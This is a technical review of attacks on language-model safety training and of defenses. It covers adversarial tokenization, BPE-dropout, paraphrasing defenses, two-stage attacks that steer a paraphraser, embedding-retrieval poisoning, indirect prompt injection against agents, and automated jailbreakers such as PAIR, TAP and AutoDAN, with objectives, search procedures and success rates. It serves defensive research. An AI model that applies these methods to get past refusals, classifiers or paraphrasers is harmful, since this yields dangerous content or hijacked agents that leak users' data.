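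Training a model on random splits might reduce such misunderstandings. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model of about one billion parameters with BPE-dropout made it more accurate on unusually tokenized text in two language benchmarks. The benchmarks don't measure refusals, and a model that gets better at understanding retokenized questions could also get better at understanding retokenized jailbreak suffixes.

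## Do unusual tokenizations weaken a model's own refusals?

Retokenization can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests, even those without an adversarial suffix. Jain and colleagues applied BPE-dropout, which skips a random share p of the tokenizer's merges, to plain AdvBench requests. At p = 0.4, the share of requests answered rose from 6% to 11% for Vicuna-7B and from 31% to 33% for Guanaco-7B, but fell from 78% to 73% for Falcon-7B-Instruct.

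These changes are small. If the test used 100 requests, as another experiment in the paper did, five percentage points is five requests. The drop on Falcon is also as large as the rise on Vicuna. The researchers also tried dropout rates up to 0.8. They report that dropout raised compliance with plain requests, and that Guanaco answered about as many without the suffix as with it. After checking by hand that the replies were coherent, they concluded that training had taught the models to refuse requests tokenized normally, but not requests whose tokenization was disrupted.

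The keyword list used to detect refusals makes the size of the effect hard to judge. Vicuna's request for clarification at p = 0.8 began with "I'm sorry", so it would count as a refusal and lower the attack success rate (ASR). A confused reply with no apology would count as a successful attack and raise the ASR.

### How far a split is from the normal one

*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) studied the effect by keeping the text of a request fixed and changing only its tokens. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which spell the same word.

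A string of n characters has n − 1 places where one token could end and the next begin, so it has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations. For a 60-character request, that limit is about 6 × 10¹⁷. Many of these splits contain pieces that aren't in the vocabulary, but the number of valid ones still grows exponentially with the text's length.

The researchers compare splits using an edit distance that counts inserted tokens and ignores deleted ones. A split's distance from the canonical tokenization is therefore the number of its tokens that the canonical one doesn't have in the same place. The split "peng · uin" is at distance 2 because both of its tokens are new. Splitting the word into seven letters gives a distance of 6, since "p" was already a separate token.

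They then tested whether models still understand text as this distance grows. They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, such as one asking for the capital of France, and drew 128 random tokenizations of each question at each distance. They tested three small open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3 (one billion parameters), Gemma 2 (two billion) and OLMo 2 (seven billion). Accuracy fell gradually with distance, so splits close to the canonical one kept most of the meaning.

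Fifteen questions is very few, but a much larger study found a similar result. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran 20 benchmarks on randomly tokenized prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. Performance generally fell further when the text was split into smaller pieces.

To test refusals, Geh and colleagues took one harmful request, for malware to attack a financial institution, and sampled 16 tokenizations at each distance from the canonical one and 32 replies to each tokenization. The canonical tokenization tended to produce the least compliance. On Llama 3, compliance rose with distance and later fell, which the researchers attribute to the request gradually losing its meaning. On OLMo 2, compliance seemed to keep rising. This is the most direct evidence that random tokenizations weaken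 refusals, but it comes from a single request.

### Searching for a split that gets an answer

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find a split that the model both understands and doesn't refuse, so Geh and colleagues also built a search. Like GCG, it tries to make an agreeable opening t as likely as possible, but it leaves the text of the request r alone, adds no suffix, and looks for the best tokenization τ:

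τ* = argmax_τ p(t | τ(r)).

There are too many tokenizations to try them all, so the program uses a greedy local search. It starts from a random tokenization, tests a sample of neighboring tokenizations at distance 2, moves to the one that makes the opening most likely, and repeats.

The researchers scored the replies from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, an automated evaluator. It gives low scores both to refusals and to replies that comply in tone but don't help with the request, which avoids much of the confusion that keyword lists cause. The table shows the average scores on AdvBench, with GCG suffixes for comparison.

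| Target model (all from 2024) | Canonical tokens | Searched tokens | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B) | 0.023 | 0.275 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.170 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.015 | 0.214 | 0.044 |

Changing only the tokens multiplied the score by between 7 and 14. The averages cover 32 replies to each request, so even a low average can include some full answers, and an attacker may need only one. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, put 1.1% of Llama 3's replies in the most harmful category with canonical tokenizations and 23.7% with tokenizations found by search.

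The table doesn't show that searching for tokens is generally stronger than searching for a suffix. The researchers ran GCG for 100 steps, compared with 500 in Jain and colleagues' experiments, and a longer run might have produced better suffixes. The ranking also varies by model. On Gemma 2, GCG was slightly ahead on AdvBench and far ahead on another set of 100 harmful requests, where it scored 0.385 against 0.104.

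The two kinds of attack can be combined. AutoDAN, an attack from 2023, uses a genetic algorithm to write text around the harmful request. On OLMo 2, it scored 0.239 on AdvBench with normal tokenization and 0.670 when the request used a tokenization found by search. On Gemma 2, the combination did slightly worse than AutoDAN alone. Unusual tokenizations can therefore strengthen a jailbreak that doesn't itself depend on exact tokens, but not on every model.

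### Why a model might understand a request but not refuse it

Geh and colleagues attribute the weaker refusals to the difference in scale between pre-training and the safety training that follows. Pre-training uses so much text that the model learns what many different splits of a word mean. Safety training uses far less data, nearly all of it canonically tokenized, so the model may learn to refuse harmful requests only when they are tokenized that way.

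Results from Zheng and colleagues complicate this explanation. When given a prompt split into characters, models with only pre-training wrote misspelled nonsense, although they often seemed to grasp the topic. Models became able to answer such prompts fluently during instruction tuning, which is also a short, late stage of training on canonical tokens. A small amount of late training can therefore carry over to unusual splits, so the small amount alone can't explain why refusals carry over less well.

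*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* looks for the fault inside the model. It measures how strongly a model leans toward refusing by comparing scores for the first token of the reply:

gap = (highest score of a refusal token, such as "Sorry") − (highest score of a compliance token, such as "Sure").

On harmful requests, three models had gaps between 1.6 and 2.6 before any instruction or safety training and between 9.0 and 15.7 after it, so most of the tendency to refuse comes from the later training. The researchers searched 30,000 examples in three public safety datasets and found no prompts with deliberately broken-up words. But their detector missed most prompts with only three inserted spaces, and the companies' training data isn't public.

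The same study suggests that the damage to refusals depends on which words are altered. On all six models tested, altering one word that signals danger in each harmful request produced more non-refusals than altering one neutral word, and BPE-dropout has no way to leave the danger words intact.

### What this means for the defense

Retokenization depends on the target model's refusal training, but it also changes the tokens of the request, which moves the request toward inputs on which that training is weaker. Paraphrasing has less of this problem because the tokenizer splits the new text in the normal way.

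As with paraphrasing, the share of harmful requests that the model answers without an adversarial suffix sets a rough floor for the ASR, but here that share must be measured with dropout on. At a dropout rate of 0.4, Vicuna answered 11% of these requests, so even if dropout had disabled every suffix, the model could still have answered more harmful requests than it did with neither a suffix nor dropout.

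The size of this effect on current models is uncertain. Geh and colleagues' high scores come from splits chosen to defeat the model, while a defender's splits are random. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, a search over where to insert spaces turned the gap negative on 86% of the requests that Qwen3-4B would have refused. Random insertion, with 20 tries per request, did so on 29%. Inserting spaces changes the text as well as the tokens, so these figures are a rough guide, but random changes are probably much less harmful than ones found by search.

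Safety classifiers, separate models that screen prompts, are also sensitive to unusual tokens. Geh and colleagues gave the classifier LlamaGuard the splits their search had found for Llama 3. It missed 16.2% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 3.3% under canonical tokenization, although nobody had optimized the splits against it. To avoid some of this risk, a system that combines such a classifier with retokenization should give the classifier the original text in its canonical tokenization.

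### Can someone who sends only text exploit this?

Most users of commercial models send text, and the provider's software chooses the tokens. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that this blocks their attack. Their search also needs the target model's token probabilities, which many companies restrict, so they say the attack has limited use against closed models. The attack remains a threat for open-weight models that an attacker runs directly.

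For services that accept tokens as input, the researchers suggest converting the tokens to text and tokenizing it again canonically. They also call this retokenizing, though it has the opposite effect from Jain and colleagues' defense. They warn that this isn't a complete solution because different tokens can spell the same string. Gemma 2's vocabulary has 8,381 pairs of such tokens, and Llama 3's has 309,862. Converting to text and back would lose the difference between them but would still remove the unusual splits, so the drawback seems to affect mainly users with legitimate reasons to send exact tokens.

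BPE-dropout partly removes the protection of a text-only interface, because a user who can't choose the tokens can still resend a request to get a new random split. A provider could prevent this by always using the same random split for the same text. The attacker would then have to change the wording slightly to get a different split.

Editing the text also changes the tokens on an undefended system. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* tested about 520,000 single-letter substitutions on four models. Every one changed the token sequence, but only 13% to 25% noticeably shifted the refusal gap. A search over inserted spaces turned the gap negative on 80% to 100% of the requests that each of five models would have refused.

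A negative gap doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. On four of the models, a judge rated 18% of the 167 resulting replies as harmful and another 30% as partly harmful. The rest began differently but avoided doing harm later in the reply. The search also requires access to the model's token scores, so a user of a commercial service would have to edit the text by trial and error.

Canonical tokenization can't undo such edits because they change the text itself. A model that reasons before it answers may resist them better. In a test of 200 requests, each with many altered versions, turning on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode lowered the attack success rate from 5.5% to 1.5%. The researchers suggest that the model reconstructs the meaning of the broken words before answering or refusing.

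### Training models to refuse broken-up requests

Jain and colleagues proposed applying BPE-dropout during fine-tuning, so that a model would learn to refuse harmful requests however they are split into tokens. No published study seems to have tested exactly this, but related work gives some idea of what might happen.

Training on varied splits helps a model answer ordinary questions correctly even when an attacker chooses the split. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* used Geh and colleagues' search to find splits that make a small Llama model answer questions about letters and words incorrectly. After normal fine-tuning, the attack reduced accuracy from 94% to 6.1%. After fine-tuning on splits drawn uniformly from all those with a given number of changes, accuracy under attack was 69.6%.

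The benefit may also extend to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages and found that unusual splits do more harm in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Fine-tuning on varied splits of English text alone made models more robust in other languages. Neither study measured refusals.

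*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* did train models to refuse, using text edits instead of BPE-dropout. The researchers altered half of the harmful training prompts with inserted spaces, swapped characters and similar changes, and paired them with refusals. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce a refusal, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer a refusal over a harmful reply. They then attacked each model with up to 200 altered versions of each of 200 requests, and checked how often it refused 250 harmless prompts.

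The table shows results for the four models where each method's best run used altered prompts. The amount of training data varied between runs.

| Target model | ASR: before / SFT / DPO | Harmless prompts refused: before / SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 37.0% / 29.5% / 35.5% | 7.2% / 8.4% / 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% / 30.5% / 28.0% | 11.2% / 30.4% / 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 8.5% / 7.5% / 11.0% | 8.0% / 13.6% / 8.0% |
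| Gemma-3-4B (2025) | 14.0% / 1.5% / 18.0% | 6.0% / 66.8% / 5.6% |

SFT nearly stopped the attack on Gemma, but the model then refused two thirds of the harmless prompts. DPO didn't cause refusals of harmless prompts, but it gave no reliable protection. Its best result was on Mistral, and when the researchers repeated that training four times with less data, the ASR varied between 20% and 37%. Most of the other changes are too small to trust, since the ASR could shift by up to 18 points depending on which model judged the replies.

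These results don't rule out Jain and colleagues' proposal. The researchers used fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added weights, and they note that more extensive training might work better. They also applied BPE-dropout only to harmful prompts. Applying it to harmless prompts too, paired with normal helpful answers, would give the model examples in which odd tokens are no reason to refuse. Until someone tests this, a provider that uses retokenization should measure how often the target model answers plain harmful requests with dropout on, using many random splits of each request.

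## Can an attacker optimize a string that survives paraphrasing?

An attacker who knows the paraphraser's weights can optimize a string that survives paraphrasing. In a test on AI agents, strings designed to get through a paraphraser succeeded in 79% of cases on one model and 54% on another, compared with 53% and 8% for strings designed without accounting for the paraphraser. There seems to be no comparable success rate for jailbreaks, or for an attacker who has to guess which model does the paraphrasing.

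An attacker can plan for a paraphraser in two ways. In a two-stage attack, the attacker finds a string that works on the target, then finds an input that makes the paraphraser output that string. In an averaging attack, the attacker searches for a string that keeps working however the paraphraser rewords it.

### Making the paraphraser write the attack

Jain and colleagues proposed the two-stage attack in the same paper that tested paraphrasing as a defense. The attacker begins by ignoring the paraphraser and running GCG on the target model M, with the usual loss for a request r, suffix s and wanted opening t:

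L₁(s) = −log p_M(t | r, s).

The attacker then searches for another text, z, which is the one they will actually send. It should make the paraphraser P, following its instruction m, output the request and the working suffix:

L₂(z) = −log p_P(r, s | m, z).

The same search program can minimize both losses. In L₂, the paraphraser replaces the target model, and the finished attack replaces "Sure, here is" as the desired output.

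The paraphraser has to be more precise than the target, though. A target can vary its opening a little and still give a harmful answer, but a suffix that depends on exact tokens may fail if the paraphraser changes one of them. The probability of a perfect output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the paraphraser samples each correct token with a probability of 95%, it produces 10 tokens without an error about 60% of the time, and 20 tokens about 36% of the time. At 99% per token, the figures are about 90% and 82%. An attacker therefore has good reason to look for a short suffix.

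Jain and colleagues checked that the paraphraser can be controlled in this way. They used LLaMA-2-7B-chat with the instruction "Please paraphrase the following prompt", and their search found an input that made it return all 10 tokens of a chosen suffix. In the example they print, the input is unreadable and much longer than the suffix. The output contains the suffix and a harmful request, neither of which appears in the input, so the search made the paraphraser write them rather than just preserve them.

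The paper's appendix lists this model as Vicuna-7B, which contradicts the main text. The difference matters because Vicuna had less safety training than the model named in the main text, so it is probably easier to push into writing such a request.

The experiment covers only one case. The researchers don't report how often such a search succeeds or how a target model responded to the output, so there is no attack success rate for the whole system. The chosen suffix consisted mostly of common English words, which are probably easier to get a language model to produce than the gibberish GCG usually finds.

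### A fuller test on AI agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the two-stage attack works from start to finish. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails, reviews or other material that an AI agent reads.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and asks for something the model is trained to refuse. In an injection, the user is the victim, and the hidden instruction may be something the agent would normally do for its user, such as unlocking the front door. The agent errs by following instructions from the wrong source. The paraphraser rewrites only the outside material, and it has less reason to refuse than when it reads an openly harmful request.

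The researchers took 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks. In half of them, the hidden instruction is to take a directly harmful action, such as making a financial transaction, and in the rest it is to find private data and send it to the attacker. One agent ran on Vicuna-7B and the other on a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to use tools. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the attacker's chosen tools, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion of what is harmful.

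The attacker had white-box access, and each agent's own model also served as the paraphraser. The attacker optimized a string s₁, placed before the hidden instruction a, to make the agent call the attacker's tool. The attacker also optimized a string s₂ to make the paraphraser turn the whole text into s₁ followed by a. On Vicuna, the planted text was s₁, a and s₂ in that order, so the paraphraser only had to repeat the beginning and drop the end. This is easier than the task in Jain and colleagues' example, where the input did not contain the desired output.

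Llama-3 was harder to attack. The researchers cut s₁ from 20 tokens to 5, which left the paraphraser less to reproduce. They also used a 150-token s₂ and searched for it for up to 2,000 steps, compared with 40 tokens and 1,000 steps on Vicuna.

| Agent's model | Plain instruction, no defense | String optimized without the paraphraser, then paraphrased | Two-stage strings, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
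| Vicuna-7B (2023) | 56% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 9% | 8% | 54% |

The two-stage strings raised the success rate by 46 percentage points, whereas a static test on Llama-3 would have suggested that an optimized string doesn't help an attacker once a paraphraser is in place. Static strings did about as well after paraphrasing as plain instructions did with no defense. Paraphrasing seems to have removed the benefit of the string and left the instruction, much as it does with GCG jailbreaks.

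The 100 cases reuse 52 hidden instructions across 16 user scenarios, so they aren't fully independent, but a difference of that size is unlikely to be chance. The rates may understate what a better attack could do, because the researchers optimized the strings only for the agent's first action, and stealing data takes two.

Using one model for both jobs made the attack easier. The attacker had to optimize against only one set of weights, and the paraphraser and the agent split text into tokens in the same way. With different tokenizers, the paraphraser could output the correct text and the agent could still split it into different tokens. Zhan and colleagues don't report how often the paraphraser returned s₁ exactly, so some successes may have come from imperfect copies, or from parts of s₂ that survived paraphrasing and influenced the agent.

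Longer inputs may be harder to attack. The InjecAgent prompts average about 1,000 tokens. On 16 cases from another benchmark, with prompts averaging about 3,800 tokens, adaptive attacks on two other defenses succeeded 31% and 44% of the time. The researchers report no paraphrasing result for those cases.

These figures can't be read as jailbreak success rates. A paraphraser with safety training may refuse to write out a harmful request, an obstacle that many injections don't face. But an injection needs one particular tool call with the right contents, while a jailbreak succeeds with any of many harmful answers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says that this makes injections much harder to optimize.

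A long unreadable string is also easy to notice. When Zhan and colleagues tried a filter for improbable text, it flagged 65% of the cases with ordinary GCG strings. But fluent strings made to pass the filter succeeded on 76% of cases with Vicuna and 61% with Llama-3. Against both a filter and a paraphraser, an attacker would need a text that passes the filter and also controls the paraphraser, but the study tested each defense only on its own.

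### Optimizing for many paraphrases at once

An averaging attack applies to paraphrases the method described earlier for random token splits. The attacker looks for one string that has a good effect on average over everything the paraphraser might write:

L(s) = E_{y ∼ P(· | m, r, s)} [−log p_M(t | y)].

Here y is a paraphrase of the request and the string. As with token splits, the attacker estimates the average E from a sample, in this case K paraphrases, y₁ to y_K:

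L(s) ≈ −(1/K) Σₖ log p_M(t | yₖ).

The loss doesn't reward any particular wording, so a paraphrase can look nothing like the original string as long as the target responds to it with the opening the attacker wants.

Gradients are of little direct use to the attacker here. The paraphraser picks whole words, so gradients computed in the target model stop at the paraphrase and can't be traced back through it to the original string. The attacker can instead change the string, sample new paraphrases, and keep the change if the replies score better on average. This requires only being able to run or query the defended system and score its replies.

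Optimizing a string to survive paraphrasing would take a lot of computation with GCG's usual settings. Testing 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, with five paraphrases per candidate, requires 1.28 million paraphrases, and the paraphraser has to generate each one token by token. A practical attack therefore has to test far fewer candidates.

The objective also pushes the search from gibberish toward readable text. To score well on average, a string needs some property that most paraphrases preserve, and paraphrasing usually preserves meaning but rarely exact tokens.

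### Paraphrased queries in a search system

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested joint optimization over several paraphrases, but the defense in that experiment paraphrased only the user's query, not the attacker's text.

They studied systems that search a collection of documents before the language model answers. An embedding model turns the query and every document into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system then gives the language model the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's, in these tests the top five. To get a document d with hidden instructions into the top five for a query q, the attacker puts a short prefix x in front of it and maximizes

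f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x, d)),

where E is here the embedding model and sim is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

The search needs no gradients, only the embedding model's ordinary output. It keeps a probability for every possible token at each position in the prefix, samples a batch of prefixes, and shifts the probabilities toward the tokens in the best-scoring ones. Attacking one query on OpenAI's embedding models could cost as little as $0.21.

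Paraphrasing the query was meant to break the match between the query and the prefix. With five paraphrases of each query, the planted document's retrieval rate typically fell by less than 10%. When the attacker optimized the prefix for several paraphrases together, the attack recovered completely, and in some cases it worked better than it had without the defense. One way to write such a joint objective is as the average similarity to the paraphrases q₁ to q_K:

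f(x) = (1/K) Σₖ sim(E(qₖ), E(x, d)).

The same study unintentionally tested rewording, because its AI agents often rewrote the user's query before searching, sometimes heavily. A ten-token prefix still got the document into the top five nearly every time. In one task with GPT-4o, using a copy of the user's query as the prefix instead worked only 56% of the time.

This is good evidence that an attacker can optimize for several wordings at once, but weak evidence that an optimized string can survive a paraphraser. The prefix always reached the embedding model exactly as the attacker wrote it, whereas a paraphrasing defense would rewrite it. Embedding models are also built to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so paraphrasing the query changes the attacker's target only slightly.

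### Searching with queries alone

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the closest published test of a paraphraser against attackers who lack its weights. They hid instructions in a calendar entry to make Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, copy the user's passport number into the calendar event, where the attacker could read it. Another model paraphrased the entry before it reached Gemini.

They used three automated attacks. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) has a language model write readable instructions and develops the most promising ones further. It has access only to Gemini's replies, and scores each reply by how many edits would turn it into the tool call the attacker wants. In the Actor-Critic attack, one model proposes instructions and another suggests improvements, based on the probability Gemini assigns to that call. Beam Search, the closest of the three to GCG, adds random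 tokens to a readable instruction and keeps those that raise this probability.

Each figure in the table is the success rate of an attack's best text on 500 conversations not used in the search.

| Attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash | No defense | Paraphrased, static attack | Paraphrased, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |

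TAP almost completely overcame the paraphraser, and it took 1,080 queries to find its best text. In the same test, ending the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information held adaptive TAP to 10.8%.

The other two attacks did worse when they adapted to the defense. An informed attacker can always send the static text instead, so the defense is no stronger against such an attacker, and the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of the risk. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the search poor feedback. If the paraphraser words the same text differently each time, poor feedback is to be expected, because a good candidate can look bad by chance.

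So the 4.8% for Beam Search mostly reflects a failed search. Even the 17.6% may be due more to the readable instruction at the start of the text than to the random tokens. No published result seems to show this kind of search producing gibberish that survives a paraphraser, and the attack that did get through used ordinary sentences.

The searches may have averaged over many paraphrases, although they weren't designed to. They scored each candidate on 25 to 50 conversations, because the attacker doesn't know what the victim has been discussing. If the paraphraser writes a new version for each conversation, the score is also an average over that many paraphrases.

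Paraphrasing had looked much better in the team's static tests on an earlier model, Gemini 1.5. In a similar task involving email, it cut the success rates of Actor-Critic and Beam Search to 1% or less and that of TAP to between 36% and 40%.

Newer models may already resist most gibberish attacks on their own. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 on injection attacks, Beam Search failed completely in the same calendar task with no paraphraser in place, but TAP still succeeded in 94.6% of cases. The team reports no test of paraphrasing on Gemini 2.5.

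An attacker without the paraphraser's weights could also use reinforcement learning, training a language model to write attacks and rewarding it whenever the target complies with the paraphrased version. The Actor-Critic attack takes its name from reinforcement learning but improves its texts through written suggestions instead. No one seems to have published results for an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against a paraphraser.

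### What if the attacker doesn't know the paraphraser?

Jain and colleagues argue that white-box results exaggerate the danger because real attackers don't know which model paraphrases their prompts or what instruction it follows. They expect the two-stage attack to be much harder in this gray-box setting, and point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID also depend largely on keeping their models secret.

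The two-stage attack is probably difficult to carry out against a finished system, because it needs the paraphraser's token probabilities and a user sees only the target's reply. The attacker would have to find the string on a substitute paraphraser and hope that it also works on the real one. Jain and colleagues listed this kind of transfer as an open question in 2023, and nobody seems to have measured it since.

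Related evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that transfer would be difficult. GCG suffixes transfer between target models, but there the attacker only needs the new model to comply in some way, while an attack on a paraphraser needs it to output a particular string. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their prefixes don't reliably transfer between embedding models with different architectures.

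Readable text seems to transfer between models better than optimized suffixes do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, studied attacks that plant a document to make a system refuse harmless questions. On one set of questions, an older attack that uses optimized suffixes succeeded 63.7% of the time on Llama-3-8B but 21.5% on GPT-5.2. Their own attack generates readable documents, using a substitute system for testing, and then applies them to targets it has never queried, including GPT-5.2. This attack's goal is nearly the opposite of a jailbreak's, so it is evidence about transfer, not about how well paraphrasing works.

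Keeping the paraphrasing model secret helps much less against an attacker who searches by sending queries. An attacker using TAP doesn't need to know which model does the paraphrasing, or even that there is one, because the replies already reflect its effect. Someone attempting a jailbreak can query the defended system directly as a user, and someone planting an injection can often practice on their own account with the same product.

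The provider can still limit how many queries an account sends and look for signs of a search. Shi and colleagues assumed no such limits, so TAP's success rate might be lower where a provider enforces them.

A company's paraphraser is easier to guess if it is a well-known open-weight model with a generic instruction such as "Paraphrase the following text." An attacker could then run the two-stage search on a copy and try the result on the company's system.

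### Random paraphrases and the cost of an attack

A paraphraser that samples its words at random copies a string exactly less reliably, and it makes the feedback to the attacker's search noisier. But as with random token splits, the attacker can resend the same prompt and hope for a paraphrase that works better.

Xiu and colleagues avoided this in their version of the defense by storing the paraphrase of each input and reusing it whenever the same input arrived. But because each candidate then always produces the same paraphrase, an attacker's search gets steadier feedback, and the final string has to survive only one rewording. No study seems to have compared stored and fresh paraphrases, or different levels of randomness, under adaptive attack.

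Jain and colleagues argue that a defense is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs. The available figures suggest that paraphrasing doesn't increase it enough to make attacks impractical. Zhan and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on one A100, a data-center graphics processor, to optimize each string. A two-stage attack needs two strings, and the one that controls the paraphraser may take longer because its search runs for more steps.

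Shi and colleagues report that a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash costs under $10. They give no cost for attacks on the model with the paraphrasing defense, where every query also requires a paraphrase. But TAP used 1,080 queries to find its best text against the paraphraser and 4,320 to find its best text against the undefended model, so the defense didn't make the search longer.

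## Why do jailbreaks written in ordinary language survive paraphrasing?

A jailbreak in ordinary language works largely through its meaning, which a paraphraser is supposed to preserve. In experiments, paraphrasing still stopped many readable jailbreaks that attackers had prepared against the undefended model, but it did much worse when the attack could query the defended system. In one test on Vicuna-13B, such an attack succeeded on 96% of requests, about as many as with no defense.

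### The argument and its weak points

A paraphraser must preserve what people ask for, or the target model will answer the wrong question. One that does this well enough for ordinary users should also preserve a semantic attack, such as a harmful request inside a story.

To see what this argument assumes, let c(x) be the probability that the target answers a harmful prompt x. With a paraphraser P in front, the attacker's chance of success is the average over all the paraphrases y that it might write:

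c̄(x) = E_{y ∼ P(· | x)} [c(y)].

If c depended only on meaning, and every paraphrase preserved the prompt's meaning exactly, c̄(x) would equal c(x) and the defense would do nothing. Paraphrasing can therefore stop a semantic attack only if it changes the meaning or if the target model's response also depends on wording.

A paraphraser might leave out the story surrounding a harmful request, or replace a euphemism with a blunt name for the crime, which would make the request easier to refuse. It might also refuse to paraphrase the prompt at all. And a target model that learned to refuse from a limited set of examples may refuse one phrasing of a request but answer another.

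Wording can matter a great deal even when the meaning stays much the same. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, as detectors of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. In its main attack, one language model explains why the detector flagged a text, a second turns the explanation into rewriting instructions, a third follows them, and a fourth checks that the meaning is still close to the original. After up to eight rounds of feedback, the rewritten texts fooled GPT-4o in 47% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset. An older attack that uses typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrasing succeeded in at most about 1% of cases.

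These models were classifying texts, not deciding whether to answer a request, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. They suggest that rewording without a particular goal seldom changes a model's decision. But the original texts were ordinary, and the models classified them correctly. A jailbreak that only just works could be much easier to disrupt by paraphrasing.

### Three ways to generate readable jailbreaks

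Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which uses one language model to attack another. The attacker model receives a harmful goal and instructions to pursue it through logical argument, an appeal to authority or role-play. The program then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt.
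2. The target replies to it.
3. A judge decides whether the reply is a successful jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacker model reads the prompt, the reply and the judge's score, and writes a new prompt.

By default, PAIR runs 30 separate conversations of up to three rounds each, or at most 90 queries per request. It found jailbreaks for 88% of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna-13B, with an average of 10 queries per success. GCG had a 56% success rate on the same model and used about 256,000 queries per request. PAIR did poorly on better-protected models, succeeding on 4% of requests on Llama-2-7B and none on Claude 2.

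PAIR needs only the target's replies, so an attacker can run it against a system with a paraphraser without changing anything.

AutoDAN (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a jailbreak that a person wrote. A language model rewrites it many times to produce a varied population of prompts. The program scores each prompt by how likely it makes the target model to open its reply agreeably, the same goal as in GCG. It keeps the best prompts, exchanges sentences between others, and occasionally has the language model rewrite one again.

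AutoDAN also tunes individual words. It gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then uses high-scoring words to replace their near-synonyms elsewhere. Liu and colleagues use a language model for AutoDAN's rewriting step because it preserves the original prompt's logic and meaning. A defender's paraphraser preserves these too, but it can undo the choice of individual words.

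The third attack uses persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP), from *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024). A fine-tuned language model rewrites a plain harmful request as a persuasive one, so the attack is itself a kind of paraphrase. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that prompts based on principles of persuasion got past the safeguards of several models, and that different models were vulnerable to different principles.

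### What a paraphrase leaves in place

In an example from Wang and colleagues, PAIR generated a prompt that cast GPT-3.5 as a criminal planning a robbery and specified how its reply should begin. The paraphraser changed most of the wording but kept the role, the robbery and the required opening, though the opening now began with "Certainly" instead of "Sure". GPT-3.5 used the new opening and wrote the plan. An instruction to agree works in many wordings, unlike a GCG suffix, which may need exact tokens.

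The same happened with a much longer AutoDAN prompt, which described an imaginary unrestricted version of the target model and gave it a long list of rules. The paraphraser reworded the text almost sentence by sentence and kept the persona, the rules and the harmful request.

Ji and colleagues had Vicuna-13B rewrite one PAIR prompt in seven ways. The prompt asked a fictional character to explain mail fraud in a world where crime is legal. Every version, including a French translation, kept the character and the story. One version, a summary, left out the claim that crime was legal but kept the request for the steps.

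Paraphrasing can also make a prompt's harm more obvious. In the charity example described earlier, Wang and colleagues' paraphraser added that the theft was unlawful and involved bypassing security measures. That prompt had no frame, such as a story or role, for the paraphraser to preserve. The researchers chose which examples to print, so we can't tell from them how often a paraphraser drops a frame or exposes the harm.

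A rewriter can try to separate the request from its frame. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* tested a model instructed to remove persuasive context and keep the original intent. After fine-tuning on persuasive prompts, the model also countered all 77 handwritten jailbreak templates in a further test. The argument about faithful paraphrasers doesn't apply to such a model, because it is designed to discard part of the meaning. But it has to distinguish the parts of a prompt the user needs from those it can remove. A novelist who asks for a scene in a thief's voice, for example, needs the frame.

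### PAIR with and without access to the defense

Wang and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, testing PAIR as both a static and an adaptive attack. They used Vicuna-13B as the attacker model and GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser, and allowed up to 20 conversations of three rounds, or 60 queries, per request. They reused the 50 AdvBench requests from their GCG test and again counted only GPT-4's top harmfulness rating as a success.

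| Target model | No defense | Paraphrased, static PAIR | Paraphrased, adaptive PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B (2023) | 92% | 20% | 96% |
| Llama-2-13B (2023) | 36% | 10% | 46% |
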